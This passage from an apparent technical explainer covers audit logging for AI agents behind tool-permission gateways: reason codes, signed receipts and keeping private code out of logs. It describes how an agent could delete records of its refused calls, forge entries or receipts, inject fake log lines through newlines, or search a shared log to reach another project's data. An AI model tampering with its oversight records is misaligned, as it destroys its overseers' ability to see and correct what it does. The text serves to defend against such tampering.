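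Reason codes should also distinguish forbidden calls from malformed ones and from gateway faults. Of the 1,702 calls that Sankar and colleagues' system stopped, 1,613 were policy denials, 17 had invalid arguments and 72 failed because of the software that connected the checker to the benchmark. Without separate codes, a team would have counted those 72 faults as forbidden attempts.

### Keeping the agent away from the log

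An agent that can write to the log can delete the record of its own refused call or add false records that blame somebody else. Anthropic's automatic check is meant to block attempts to disable logging, but it relies on a model and sometimes misses them. It is safer to send the records to a system the agent has no credentials for. This is easier in GitHub's design, which runs the gateway and the agent in separate containers, than on a laptop where both run under Alice's account.

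The agent chooses some of the text in each record, such as the name of the requested repository. If the gateway wrote that name into a plain text file, a line break in the name could create a fake entry that looks genuine. JSON avoids this because it encodes line breaks inside strings.

With signing switched on, *protect-mcp* issues a receipt for each decision, signed with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it offline. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key issued the receipt and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the gateway decided correctly. It also can't reveal that another receipt was deleted unless the receipts are numbered or linked, and ScopeBlind's sample has no field for either. By default, the signing key and the receipts are files on the machine that runs the gateway, so an agent with unrestricted access to that machine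 could delete receipts or sign forged ones.

### Private code in the log

A denial record contains no file from `payroll`, because the gateway never fetched one. Records of permitted calls are riskier. Docker's `audit-logger.sh` logs responses, so in a session bound to `payroll` it could copy salaries into the log. The demonstration stack for Tuskira's gateway stores agents' requests to language models and the replies, up to 1 MiB each, for administrators to read in a console. Help Net Security points out that the stored data includes any prompts and code the agents send, and that one setting turns the storage off.

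Arguments can also contain private text. If an agent that has read `payroll` tries to post a salary as a comment in `webshop`, the gateway refuses the call, but a log that keeps every argument will contain the salary. The sample record avoids this by storing the repository's name and leaving out the text the agent tried to write. A team that needs to compare such texts can store a digest made with a secret key. An ordinary digest would protect a salary poorly, because someone could compute the digests of all likely amounts and look for a match.

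Repository names can be sensitive too, as Jupiter Star was in Invariant Labs' demonstration, so agents shouldn't be able to read the log or write to it. A central log collects material from many sessions. If an agent bound to `webshop` could search it, the agent might find names or code from `payroll` without making a forbidden call to GitHub.
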